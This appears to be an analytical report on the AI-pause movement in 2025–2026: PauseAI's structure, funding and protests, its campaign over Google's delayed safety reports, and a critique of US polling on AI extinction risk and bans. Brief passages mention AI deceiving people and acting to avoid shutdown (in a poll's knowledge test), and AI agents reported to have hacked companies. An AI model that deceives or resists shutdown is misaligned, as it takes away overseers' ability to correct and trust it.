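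In September 2025 PauseAI deleted "temporary" from its public statement because some supporters thought it implied a short wait. The pause would last until developers knew how to build the most powerful systems safely and people could keep them under democratic control. It would therefore have no end date, much like the prohibition FLI proposed a month later. The main difference is that PauseAI's pause would begin with today's frontier models, well before anyone was close to superintelligence.

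PauseAI Global is a Dutch foundation, registered in February 2024, with three unpaid board members (PauseAI's *Legal Information*). It coordinates the national chapters and gives new ones their initial funding. PauseAI UK used to be a division of the global body but now has to raise its own funds. PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore registered in California in January 2024, has always run separately and cooperates with the others only informally. Meindertsma now chairs the global board, and Maxime Fournes had become chief executive by February 2026.

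### Members, money and marchers

PauseAI reported "over 600 members" and chapters in 13 countries in September 2025, but did not define a member. On its donation page, it counts more than 1,000 people who have "joined" and describes many, but not all, of them as active. Over 700 people had signed its statement, though signing takes only a moment. Far fewer people do the work. In the first half of 2026, Miller estimated that PauseAI UK had about 20 volunteers who worked behind the scenes for more than three hours a month, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably come to an event when asked.

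The other measures of size are also modest. PauseAI claimed to be active in "more than 14 countries" by February 2026, barely more than in the previous September. It advertised four paid jobs in September 2025: a policy director, a community manager and leaders for the British and French chapters. PauseAI UK cost about £100,000 a year to run in early 2026, and PauseAI said its resources since 2023 totalled about $600,000.

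Protest turnout is a better measure of commitment than membership, because each marcher has to give up part of a day. The London protests are the easiest to compare.

| Date | Protest in London | Organisers | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Outside Google DeepMind | PauseAI UK | 2 |
| 30 June 2025 | Outside Google DeepMind | PauseAI UK | A few dozen |
| 28 February 2026 | March through King's Cross | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | About 300 at its peak |
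| 21 November 2026 | March from the BBC to Downing Street | PauseAI UK | About 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | March from the BBC to Downing Street | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug | Hundreds |

Attendance estimates for June 2025 range from about 60 to 75. Some accounts give 500 for the February march, but according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, that was Pull the Plug's total for the whole day, including a discussion meeting afterwards. The peak of 300 is more comparable to the other estimates, but it still overstates PauseAI's own following, since Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mainly with AI's present harms, brought roughly half the crowd.

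After the February march, Miller suggested that PauseAI UK's protests were doubling in size about every seven months. A sceptic replied that the early protests had barely grown and that the latest one was a joint event. Miller conceded most of this, saying that he had not meant the seven-month figure literally and that turnout depended heavily on how much work he put into organising. The November march still drew more than the roughly 710 people that doubling every seven months from 300 would have produced.

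By November, though, AI had become much bigger news. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI might soon wipe out humanity. The press also reported that AI agents had hacked companies and that an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% (IBTimes UK, *'10% Chance of Extinction'*, 2026). PauseAI UK protested outside Downing Street on 15 September. Foot reported that "tens of thousands" had signed up to the campaign within days. Miller told him that growth had been steady for three years "and then suddenly last week it has all completely changed".

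PauseAI was ready to use this surge, though it did not cause it. It had a well-known name, a website and people who knew how to organise a march. This fits Miller's strategy of leaving mass persuasion to other groups and to AI's progress, and recruiting people once they are worried.

### The campaign against Google DeepMind

PauseAI's most successful campaign was about a missing document. At the Seoul summit, Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies voluntarily agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to say whether outsiders such as government institutes had helped test them.

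On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document in which it usually reports safety tests. On 9 April Fortune (2025) accused Google of reneging on its promises, including those it had made at the White House in 2023. Tulsee Doshi, a Google manager, had said that the release was "experimental" and that the company had already run safety tests. But TIME later pointed out that Google had by then offered the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

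Google published a short model card 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document, which reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The document mentioned outside testers but did not name them. Google would not tell Fortune whether any government had taken part in the testing.

On 30 June PauseAI's supporters acted out a courtroom scene outside DeepMind's London offices (Briefly's *Protesters accuse Google of breaking its promises on AI safety*). PauseAI made three demands of the company:

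1. Treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it.
2. Publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models.
3. State which government agencies and independent groups test each model, and when.

PauseAI said openly that its ultimate goal was still a moratorium on frontier AI. But that day it demanded only that Google keep its word, so a politician could support its demands without believing that AI might kill everyone. PauseAI's members emailed their MPs, and 60 parliamentarians from more than ten parties signed an open letter with the same demands. The signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne, the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford. Croft compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public to report when the brakes don't work.

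TIME broke the story on 29 August. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone "rigorous safety checks", including by Britain's AI Security Institute (Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). It also told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested the model privately, but acknowledged that the institute had received it only after the public release. Google had earlier failed to answer a journalist's question about government testing, so the letter and TIME's reporting very probably led it to disclose this.

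Whether Google broke its promises is less clear than the letter suggests. A critic on an AI safety forum pointed out that the companies had promised to publish their findings, but not to do so on release day. The critic also thought that Meta and xAI were far worse, and that the greatest danger comes from models a company uses internally before release. A defender of the letter replied that Google had plainly broken one promise by refusing to say whether governments were involved. The critic then agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied. Miller told TIME that PauseAI chose Google because DeepMind is based in London.

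### Did the letter change Google's behaviour?

A few months after the letter, Google gave the AI Security Institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release. PauseAI UK lists this among its achievements as a "notable" development after the letter, which implies, but does not state, that the letter led to it.

The timing is consistent with Google responding to the campaign, and the letter had embarrassed the company over early access in the country where DeepMind has its headquarters. But the letter's three demands concerned definitions, deadlines and disclosure, and Google could have met them all while still giving the institute its models late. If Google was responding to the campaign, it was responding more to the admission in TIME than to the parliamentarians' demands.

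Google had other reasons to change. Journalists had criticised it since April, and it published both versions of the model card before PauseAI's protest, so PauseAI cannot take credit for them. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI began to apply on 2 August 2025, which gave every large developer a reason to test more carefully and keep better records. Google may also have planned earlier testing for Gemini 3 Pro because it was a more capable model. The institute had already worked on Gemini 2.5, so it and Google had earlier work to build on.

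The letter may have made early access somewhat more likely, or Google may have granted it anyway. Testimony from people at Google or the institute could settle this, but none has come out. There is better evidence that PauseAI UK prompted the disclosure in August than that it prompted the change that followed.

PauseAI also gained contacts in Parliament. PauseAI UK proposed and helped to organise a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, the House of Commons' second debating chamber, in December 2025. Miller believes that three MPs (Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam) used its notes in their speeches. Mohamed later tabled an amendment that the group had proposed to a cybersecurity bill. Other efforts attracted little interest. Two MPs, one peer and a handful of staff came to a film screening the group held in Parliament in October. In the United States, PauseAI's supporters were among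 those who lobbied senators against the moratorium on state laws.

### Who paid for the revival

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid for much of the campaigning. In September 2025, PauseAI announced a grant from FLI and said the money would let it be "bigger, better, and louder than ever before". FLI made a separate grant of $200,000 to the American group, according to FLI's *PauseAI US* (2026). That is a large sum for an organisation that had earlier budgeted about $260,000 a year for salaries. PauseAI Global paid all of PauseAI UK's costs until mid-2026, so FLI's money probably helped pay for the London protests too.

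The Future of Life Institute (FLI) can afford this because of a single gift. Its income rose from about $480,000 in 2020 to $550 million in 2021 (InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*), when Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of Ethereum, gave it a fortune in cryptocurrency. FLI calls Buterin its largest donor "by far" but says he has no role in its decisions. It refuses money from Big Tech and from companies trying to build AGI. It raised little in 2025 and covered the gap from its reserves. Money from the cryptocurrency boom thus helped to finance the protests of 2025 and 2026. MIRI had its own donors and paid for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* separately.

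FLI therefore organised or paid for the October statement, the poll it released with the statement and the best-known protest group. Someone who saw all three in the news might have taken them for independent signs that the public was turning against superintelligence. Polls by organisations with no stake in the result are better evidence of what the public thinks.

But FLI did not invent the movement. PauseAI had existed for more than two years before it announced the grant, FLI publishes its grants, and nobody has shown that FLI paid people to sign or march. FLI also funds a group that asks for more than FLI itself does.

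Dependence on one funder also makes the protest groups fragile. In 2026 PauseAI UK had only enough money for about three months, even at minimum spending. By contrast, the AI industry's lobbyists announced in 2025 that they would spend more than $100 million to fight regulation.

### The coalition of 2026

The February 2026 march brought together two groups that had often disagreed. AI safety campaigners worry mainly about future systems that nobody can control, while AI ethics campaigners worry about harm from current systems. Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, had set up Pull the Plug in late 2025. They want citizens' assemblies with legal power over how companies develop AI. Lurken told Transformer that campaigners did not have to choose between present harms and future dangers.

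The marchers went from OpenAI's London offices to those of Meta and Google. PauseAI (2026) called on the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause. Many in the crowd had come for other reasons. A group of picture-book authors and illustrators carried a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything", and others talked about jobs, water and electricity. Global Action Plan, which organised demonstrations against data centres that weekend, supported the march.

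Unions and environmental groups became more prominent in the autumn. In the United States, the campaign group Irreplaceable called a national walkout for 20 October to demand a freeze on AI. Its 18 partners included National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the consumer group Public Citizen, but not PauseAI US (Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*). Protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters that day and called on Congress to regulate the industry (KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’*).

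A broad coalition has drawbacks for people whose main concern is extinction. One supporter complained that a protest had felt like a generic left-wing demonstration against big tech, and a chant mocking "techbros" set off a long argument within PauseAI. Protests like that could drive away conservatives such as Steve Bannon, who had signed FLI's statement. A broad coalition can also leave extinction out of its message. Pull The Plug's invitation to the December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, and offers blocs for climate activists, trade unionists and students, but does not mention extinction.

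PauseAI UK wants to keep extinction at the centre while drawing people in with more familiar worries, such as job losses and autonomous weapons. Two London marches at the end of the year suggest it doesn't always need the wider coalition. About 1,000 people, most of them young, came to its own march on 21 November (CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*). Two weeks later, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug drew hundreds along the same route (Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). Rough counts from two marches can't show which message works better, but they don't support the idea that extinction is too strange a cause to attract a crowd.

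### Why so few people marched

A thousand people is still a small protest for a city that regularly sees far larger ones. Even if only 20,000 people had signed up to PauseAI's campaign in September, and all the November marchers were among them, just one in twenty turned out. Germany had seen hardly any protests of this kind before PauseAI's Berlin rally in September 2026 (Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI*).

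Part of the explanation is that marches need people to advertise them and keep in touch with those who sign up, and about 20 regular volunteers can't do that for tens of thousands of people. Miller has found that turnout rises with the effort he puts in, which suggests that more staff would bring out more of the people who already agree.

The nature of the threat matters too. Someone who opposes a data centre can point to the site and go to a planning meeting. Extinction has no local site and would affect everyone equally, so each person can leave the protesting to somebody else. Benjamin Schmidt, who leads PauseAI in Germany, used to assume that nobody would be foolish enough to build a machine they couldn't control, and that if someone did, other people would deal with it. He later gave up his doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign.

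Others who take the danger literally have made similar sacrifices. Laiba Rehman, a student who volunteers for PauseAI, put her astrophysics degree on hold because she thinks AI could cause extinction within two years. She told Huck, in *The people fighting back against an AI future*, that she cries about it a few times a week. Most people who tell pollsters they worry about AI are probably far less distressed, and they may doubt that marching would achieve anything when most of the companies and governments involved are abroad.

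The small crowds limit how much public support PauseAI can offer politicians. At its conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, one MEP told the organisers that she agreed with them but could not act without public support.

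## What did people say when pollsters asked about extinction and a ban?

Polls found far more support for the campaigners' demands than the size of their marches suggested. In two 2025 polls, about two-thirds of American adults supported a pause in developing advanced AI, and in a third poll, 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. But the answers depended heavily on the question. In a 2026 poll, only 27% of voters called human extinction from AI likely, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Voters who had to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful AI preferred the standards by about three to one.

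### The Future of Life Institute's poll

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) commissioned the poll it released with its October statement. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The margin of error was 2.2 points.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that respondents read a description of the technology before giving their opinions. The description defined superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Its examples ranged from solving centuries-old mathematical problems to planning that could "outmaneuver human organizations". Respondents also read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build such systems, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description added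 that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

Pollsters have to explain superhuman AI because many people have never thought about it. This explanation was fairly even-handed about benefits and risks. But its forecast of months or weeks is disputed, and people who had just read it may have been more cautious than those who hadn't.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. On AI policy more broadly, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe.

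Respondents rated each approach separately and could support as many as they liked, so the policy figures show how many people found each approach acceptable, not which one they preferred. Regulation "like software" was more popular than the pause, although companies can release most software without anyone's approval. Among respondents who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was their most popular option, so some must have supported both.

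Some respondents also seem to have misread one question. When Bryson Gillette asked about reasons not to develop superhuman AI, 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason and 23% called it a bad one. Some of the 23% probably meant that extinction would be bad, since it is hard to believe that nearly a quarter of Americans would dismiss it as an objection.

Bryson Gillette also found that people who scored higher on a test of what AI can do were more cautious about it. Among the highest scorers, 72% wanted superhuman AI delayed until it was safe or never developed, against 49% of the lowest scorers. The test's correct answers included statements that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so it partly measured how dangerous people believed AI to be, which makes the link with caution less surprising. People who rated their own knowledge of AI as advanced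 were more favourable to AI companies.

### What Max Tegmark's 95% includes

In the press release for the October statement, Future of Life Institute (FLI) president Max Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure includes everyone except the 5% who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. Transformer, whose publisher receives money from FLI, reported how the 64% divides between "never" and "only once safe". The rest of the breakdown comes from Bryson Gillette's totals.

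| Position on superhuman AI | Share | Part of Tegmark's 95%? |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% | Yes |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 34% | Yes |
| A middle group that the pollster calls "ambiguous" | 16% | Yes |
| Develop it through normal business processes | About 11% | Yes |
| Everyone else, including any who were unsure | About 4% | Yes |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | No |

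The 11% and the 4% are what remains after subtracting the published figures, so rounding could change each by a point or so.

Tegmark's sentence is defensible if "race" means going as fast as possible, which excludes people who want companies to develop superhuman AI at an ordinary commercial pace. But the press release also described the 5% as everyone who supported "the current status quo of unregulated development". The 11% who favoured normal business processes could reasonably say they supported the status quo too. Counting them would raise its support to 16%, more than three times FLI's figure.

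The poll supports the claim that 64% object to what the companies are doing, but most readers would probably take "95% don't want a race" to mean that 95% do. Tegmark was more careful when he told The Blaze, a conservative news site, that "Less than 5% of Americans actually want a race to superintelligence". The published figure is 5%, not less, but this version describes only the people who chose the fastest option.

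### How many people expect AI to end humanity?

Pollsters with no campaign to promote have asked about AI and the fate of humanity in several ways, and their results range from 16% to 69%. The lowest figure comes from YouGov (2025), which asked people to compare possible causes of extinction, and the highest from Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025). The figure of 53% expecting destruction comes from Yahoo/YouGov (2025), and the 27% from a poll for the magazine The Argument, which the magazine's director of political data, Jain (2026), describes in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

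| Poll | Who answered | What the pollster asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 US adult citizens | Which of these are most likely to cause human extinction? (up to three) | 16% chose robots or AI |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% said likely |
| Yahoo/YouGov, 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely is it that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point? | 53% said likely |
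| Verasight, 30 July–4 August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | How concerned are you about "AI dominating humans"? | 69% were at least somewhat concerned |

Verasight asked how concerned people were about AI dominating humans, which could happen without extinction. Being concerned about an outcome is also different from expecting it. Concern depends on both how probable the outcome seems and how bad it would be, and almost nothing would be worse than extinction. A woman who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone could truthfully tell one pollster that there is some chance of extinction, another that she is very concerned about it, and a third that it is unlikely.

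Answers to a question about concern can also reflect general unease. In March 2025, YouGov found that 37% of Americans were concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In a separate YouGov survey that asked about "a technology" instead of AI, 41% were concerned. "A technology" also covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, so if people had weighed each danger separately, many more might have been concerned about technology as a whole. The small difference suggests that many were expressing a broader distrust, although the surveys took place at different times.

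YouGov's August question measures how AI compares with other threats. AI came fifth, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). Someone who thought AI quite likely to kill everyone could still have picked three other causes, and someone who expected humanity to survive could have picked AI because the other options, which included zombies, seemed even less plausible. Answers also differed by party. Among Democrats, 56% picked climate change, compared with only 12% of Republicans. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to pick AI (18% to 12%).

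The Yahoo/YouGov poll comes closest to finding that most Americans expect AI to kill them, but several features of the question make this too strong a reading:

- Only 20% called the destruction of humanity "very likely". The other 34% said "somewhat likely", and the total is 53% because of rounding.
- The list of answers had no "not sure", so people with no opinion had to pick a side or skip the question.
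- "At some point in the future" has no limit, so a respondent could have been thinking of the next decade or the next millennium.
- "Destroy humanity" can mean ruining human society as well as killing every human being.

Other answers in the same survey don't fit well with a literal belief in extinction. Immediately before this question, 47% of respondents said that AI would have a mostly negative effect on humanity, so at least 6% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity but did not call its effect mostly negative. In the same list of predictions, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that people could no longer control it. At least 24% must have thought both likely. The two predictions do not strictly contradict each other, but few people who had thought about them carefully would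 expect both. Many respondents seem to have judged each statement by whether it sounded plausible.

Pollsters can reduce some of these problems by setting a time limit. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 Americans about the risk of extinction in the next 10 years and the next 50. Pollsters can also make a question conditional, but the answers then apply only under that condition. In FLI's poll, two-thirds of adults said that if companies built advanced AI without proper safeguards, the chance of it causing "significant harm to humanity" would be 61% or more. Significant harm could also fall far short of extinction.

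The Argument's 27% is about half of Yahoo's 53%, even though both polls asked what was likely. The Argument polled registered voters, seven months after Yahoo polled all adults. The passage of time is unlikely to explain the lower figure, because AI was, if anything, a more alarming subject by mid-2026. The wording may explain part of the gap, since "destroy" can describe a ruined society with survivors and "extinct" leaves much less room for that reading. Even the lower figure means that more than a quarter of registered voters thought AI was likely to end the human race.

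### Why so few voters make AI a priority

Very few of the voters who thought AI was likely to cause extinction considered it a top issue. When The Argument asked voters for their top two issues, only 6% named AI. Of all voters, 25% thought extinction from AI was likely but left AI out of their top two, while about 2% thought it was likely and included AI.

This means roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction ranked AI among their top two issues, compared with between 5% and 6% of other voters. Both figures are approximate because of rounding, but voters who expected AI to end humanity were hardly more likely than others to treat it as an important political issue. Most voters who did prioritize AI must have had other reasons, such as jobs.

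Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. He also compares AI to abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights nationwide, polls did not show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. If he is right, a visible disaster could quickly turn a weakly held fear into a major issue.

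Tegmark gave The Blaze a different explanation, saying that many people keep quiet because they feel powerless or fear being called Luddites. FLI's own poll partly supports this. Although most respondents opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions, 67% expected someone to build it, and only 23% expected technical limits or governments to prevent it. Voters who think an outcome is inevitable have less reason to choose a candidate who promises to stop it.

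A third possibility is that many people do not hold the belief firmly. Someone may tell a pollster that extinction is likely after a few seconds' thought and not think about it again for months. The inconsistent answers to Yahoo/YouGov suggest this is common. The three explanations can all be true of different voters, so campaigners need more than one argument. They need to tell voters who feel powerless that a ban could work, but they still need to persuade voters who barely believe the answer they gave that extinction is likely.

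### Regulation, a pause or a ban

Verasight's question about a pause is the best independent check on FLI's. In the same survey of 1,509 adults, Verasight asked respondents whether they supported a temporary pause on AI that could "outperform humans at most tasks" until stronger regulations were in place. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% were in favour, 16% against and 17% unsure. FLI's 64% is close to this, so FLI's sponsorship does not seem to have inflated its result.

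However, both questions were easy to agree with. Verasight said that "some experts" had proposed the pause but did not mention that other experts opposed it. Its pause would end once governments passed stronger regulations, whereas FLI's would continue until developers proved the technology safe, a much harder test. Support was about the same for both, which suggests that respondents reacted more to the word "pause" than to the conditions for ending it.

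Sponsors have more influence over which questions get asked and which answers reach the headlines. Even when a polling firm follows good methods, its client can choose to publicise the numbers most useful to it. FLI publicised the 64%, 73% and 5% figures, but its summary did not mention that "regulation like software" had been more popular than a pause.

Support for government action is similar in polls that don't mention a pause or ban. In a telephone survey of 1,562 adults between 3 and 7 April 2025, months before the autumn campaigns, 69% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the same survey, 54% said they did not know enough to judge whether the people leading AI development represented their interests. Many people will evidently say they have no opinion if a pollster lets them, which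 is another reason to be careful with questions that force them to choose.

The most informative questions make people choose between policies. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours AI regulation, put three such choices to 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The poll's reported margin of error is 4.2 points (AI Policy Institute, *AI Toplines*, 2026).

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
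|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or an outright ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| An outright ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Among the same voters, 63% chose a ban when the alternative was leaving AI unregulated, but only 21% did when the alternative was standards. A campaigner could truthfully report that voters preferred a ban to no regulation by nearly four to one, and an opponent could truthfully report that they preferred standards to a ban by three to one. Most of those who chose a ban in the first comparison would have preferred something milder.

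### How much support a prohibition has

The ban in the AI Policy Institute's poll covered "more-powerful AI", which would include the next ordinary model from any leading company. FLI's proposed prohibition covers only superintelligence, so it would interfere less with AI that people already use and might well do better than 21% against mandatory standards, though how much better is uncertain. In FLI's poll, 57% opposed developing even expert-level AI under current conditions, close to the 64% who opposed developing superhuman AI. But the share who said "never" rose from 17% for expert-level AI to 30% for superhuman AI.

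That 30% is the clearest measure of support for a permanent ban. The 34% who would wait for confirmation of safety are harder to classify. Their answer matches the first condition in FLI's October statement, scientific consensus on safety, but people who want drugs tested before sale don't usually describe that as a ban on new drugs. Many of the 34% might be just as happy with licensing rules that required companies to prove an AI system was safe before building it. Such rules could amount to a ban if no company could meet the standard, but most respondents probably did not have that in mind.

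In FLI's poll, only 16% were content for companies to build superhuman AI through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. The poll is stronger evidence that FLI's second condition, strong public buy-in for superintelligence, remained unmet than that the public was demanding a ban. The distinction matters because public reluctance could be enough to keep an existing ban in place, but a legislature needs active support to pass one.

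Support might also fall once opponents began to argue against a ban. In none of these polls were people asked whether they would accept international inspections, lost investment or the risk of another country continuing to develop the technology. In FLI's poll, 59% of respondents thought that competing with other countries was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Some of them must also have been among the 64% who wanted to wait or never build it, and a campaign that stressed Chinese competition could change their minds. All the respondents were Americans, so the polls don't show whether people in China or Europe would support the international agreement that a lasting ban would need.

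Later polls found more support for slowing AI development than for stopping it. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted in September 2026 after much more alarming news, 47% said companies should slow down and 30% said they should stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported support for a bill that combined a pause with a ban on superintelligence, so its figure can't show how many voters would have backed the ban alone.

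## Did the campaigning change public opinion?

Surveys that repeat the same question give little sign that the campaigns of late 2025 changed what Americans think about extinction. YouGov found that 43% were concerned about AI ending the human race in June 2025, before the book and the October statement, and 45% in spring 2026. A two-point change is too small to detect reliably in polls of about 1,100 people, so a modest effect remains possible. Concern seems to have risen by September 2026, but by then people inside the AI companies were also issuing alarming warnings.

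### YouGov's question about the end of humanity

Comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI is rare, as Our World in Data points out. YouGov has the best series on extinction. Since April 2023 it has asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth".

| Dates of poll | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
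| Early April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 US adults | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 US adults | – | – | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 14% | 23% | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% |

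Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives the December 2024 figure. The 23% for March 2025 is the total minus the share who were very concerned.

YouGov ran the second poll of April 2023 because people had criticised the first. Respondents to the first poll had just read a question about a pause that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have alarmed them. In the second, YouGov moved that question later, asked about eight other possible causes of extinction and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. The total was again 46%. This suggests that neighbouring questions don't affect the answers much, and that polling adult citizens instead of all adults makes little difference, since non-citizens are a small share of American adults.

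Concern was lower when YouGov (2023) asked again that November, and it kept falling through 2024 while the first wave of campaigning faded. It had recovered to 45% by YouGov's April 2026 poll, almost exactly the same level as at the start of the series three years earlier.

The margin of error on a change between two polls is larger than the margin on either poll. For margins of 3.8 and 4 points, it is the square root of 3.8² + 4², or about 5.5 points. The six-point rise that YouGov reported between March and June 2025 is barely larger than that, and before rounding it could have been little more than five points. Combining polls reduces the margin to about 4 points. The two polls before the rise average 36.5% and the two after it average 44%, a gap of 7.5 points, so concern almost certainly increased at some point in 2025 or early 2026.

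The timing makes it hard to credit the campaigns with most of the rise since March 2025, because three-quarters of it had happened by YouGov's June poll. That poll ended eleven weeks before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale and almost four months before the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released its statement. MIRI had announced the book in May, and PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind on the last day of polling, but probably few Americans noticed either.

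The book's publication, the hunger strikes, the October statement and the February march in London all happened between the polls of June 2025 and April 2026. Concern rose by two points between those polls, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 3.5 points to a rise of about 7.5.

The effect of a successful campaign could easily fall within that range. If five million American adults heard Yudkowsky or Soares in an interview and one in five became newly concerned about extinction, that would be a million people. Few authors could hope to persuade that many, but they would make up only about 0.4% of American adults. YouGov would have to interview roughly 200,000 people in each poll to tell such a change from chance.

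### Pew's broader question

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has a longer series on the more general question of whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
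|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Nearly all the change came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the total jumped by 14 points. The pause letter and the extinction statement appeared in those months, but hundreds of millions of people were also discovering ChatGPT, and the series cannot separate the two. (The 2021 question had slightly different wording.)

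Between June 2025 and June 2026, a period that covers all the main campaigns, the share of respondents who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 50% to 52%. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 people with a margin of error of 1.8 points, so two surveys of that size would have to differ by about 2.5 points for the change to be statistically significant. Pew's question also doesn't measure belief in extinction risk directly. Someone who came to believe that superintelligence would kill everyone might still enjoy the AI on their phone and tell Pew that they were equally excited and concerned. But the campaigns did not set off a general turn against AI in their first nine months.

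The overall share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI held steady, but among those under 30 it rose by 16 points in two years, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell by nine. Pew links the worry among young adults to jobs. The share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

### The polls of September 2026

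Extinction risk from AI became a leading news story in September 2026. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", and within days company leaders were calling for a slowdown. Several pollsters conducted surveys that month.

In a Politico survey of more than 2,000 adults, about two-thirds thought there was at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). The exact figure is probably the 63% in Common Dreams' headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Of all respondents, 17% were "almost certain" that AI could wipe everyone out, while 22% saw a very small risk or none. Only 26% thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt, and 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause in development.

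CBS News found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Later that month, 73% told Quinnipiac University they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned.

The differences between these numbers and those of 2025 probably reflect different poll questions rather than a trend. Read as a trend, they would mean that fear rose ten points from Yahoo/YouGov's 53% while support for a pause fell from Verasight's 67% to 48%, which is implausible. It is easier to agree that an outcome has a "moderate" chance than that it is likely, and Politico's respondents could instead say that companies should keep building powerful AI for its benefits.

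Part of the gap between YouGov's 45% in April and Quinnipiac's 73% comes from differences between the polls. In YouGov's poll, 18% of respondents were unsure, compared with about 2% in Quinnipiac's. Leaving out the unsure raises YouGov's figure to 54%, which closes about a quarter of the gap. Quinnipiac also asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, a much weaker claim than saying it will end the human race. The September news may explain some of the rest, but nobody can say how much.

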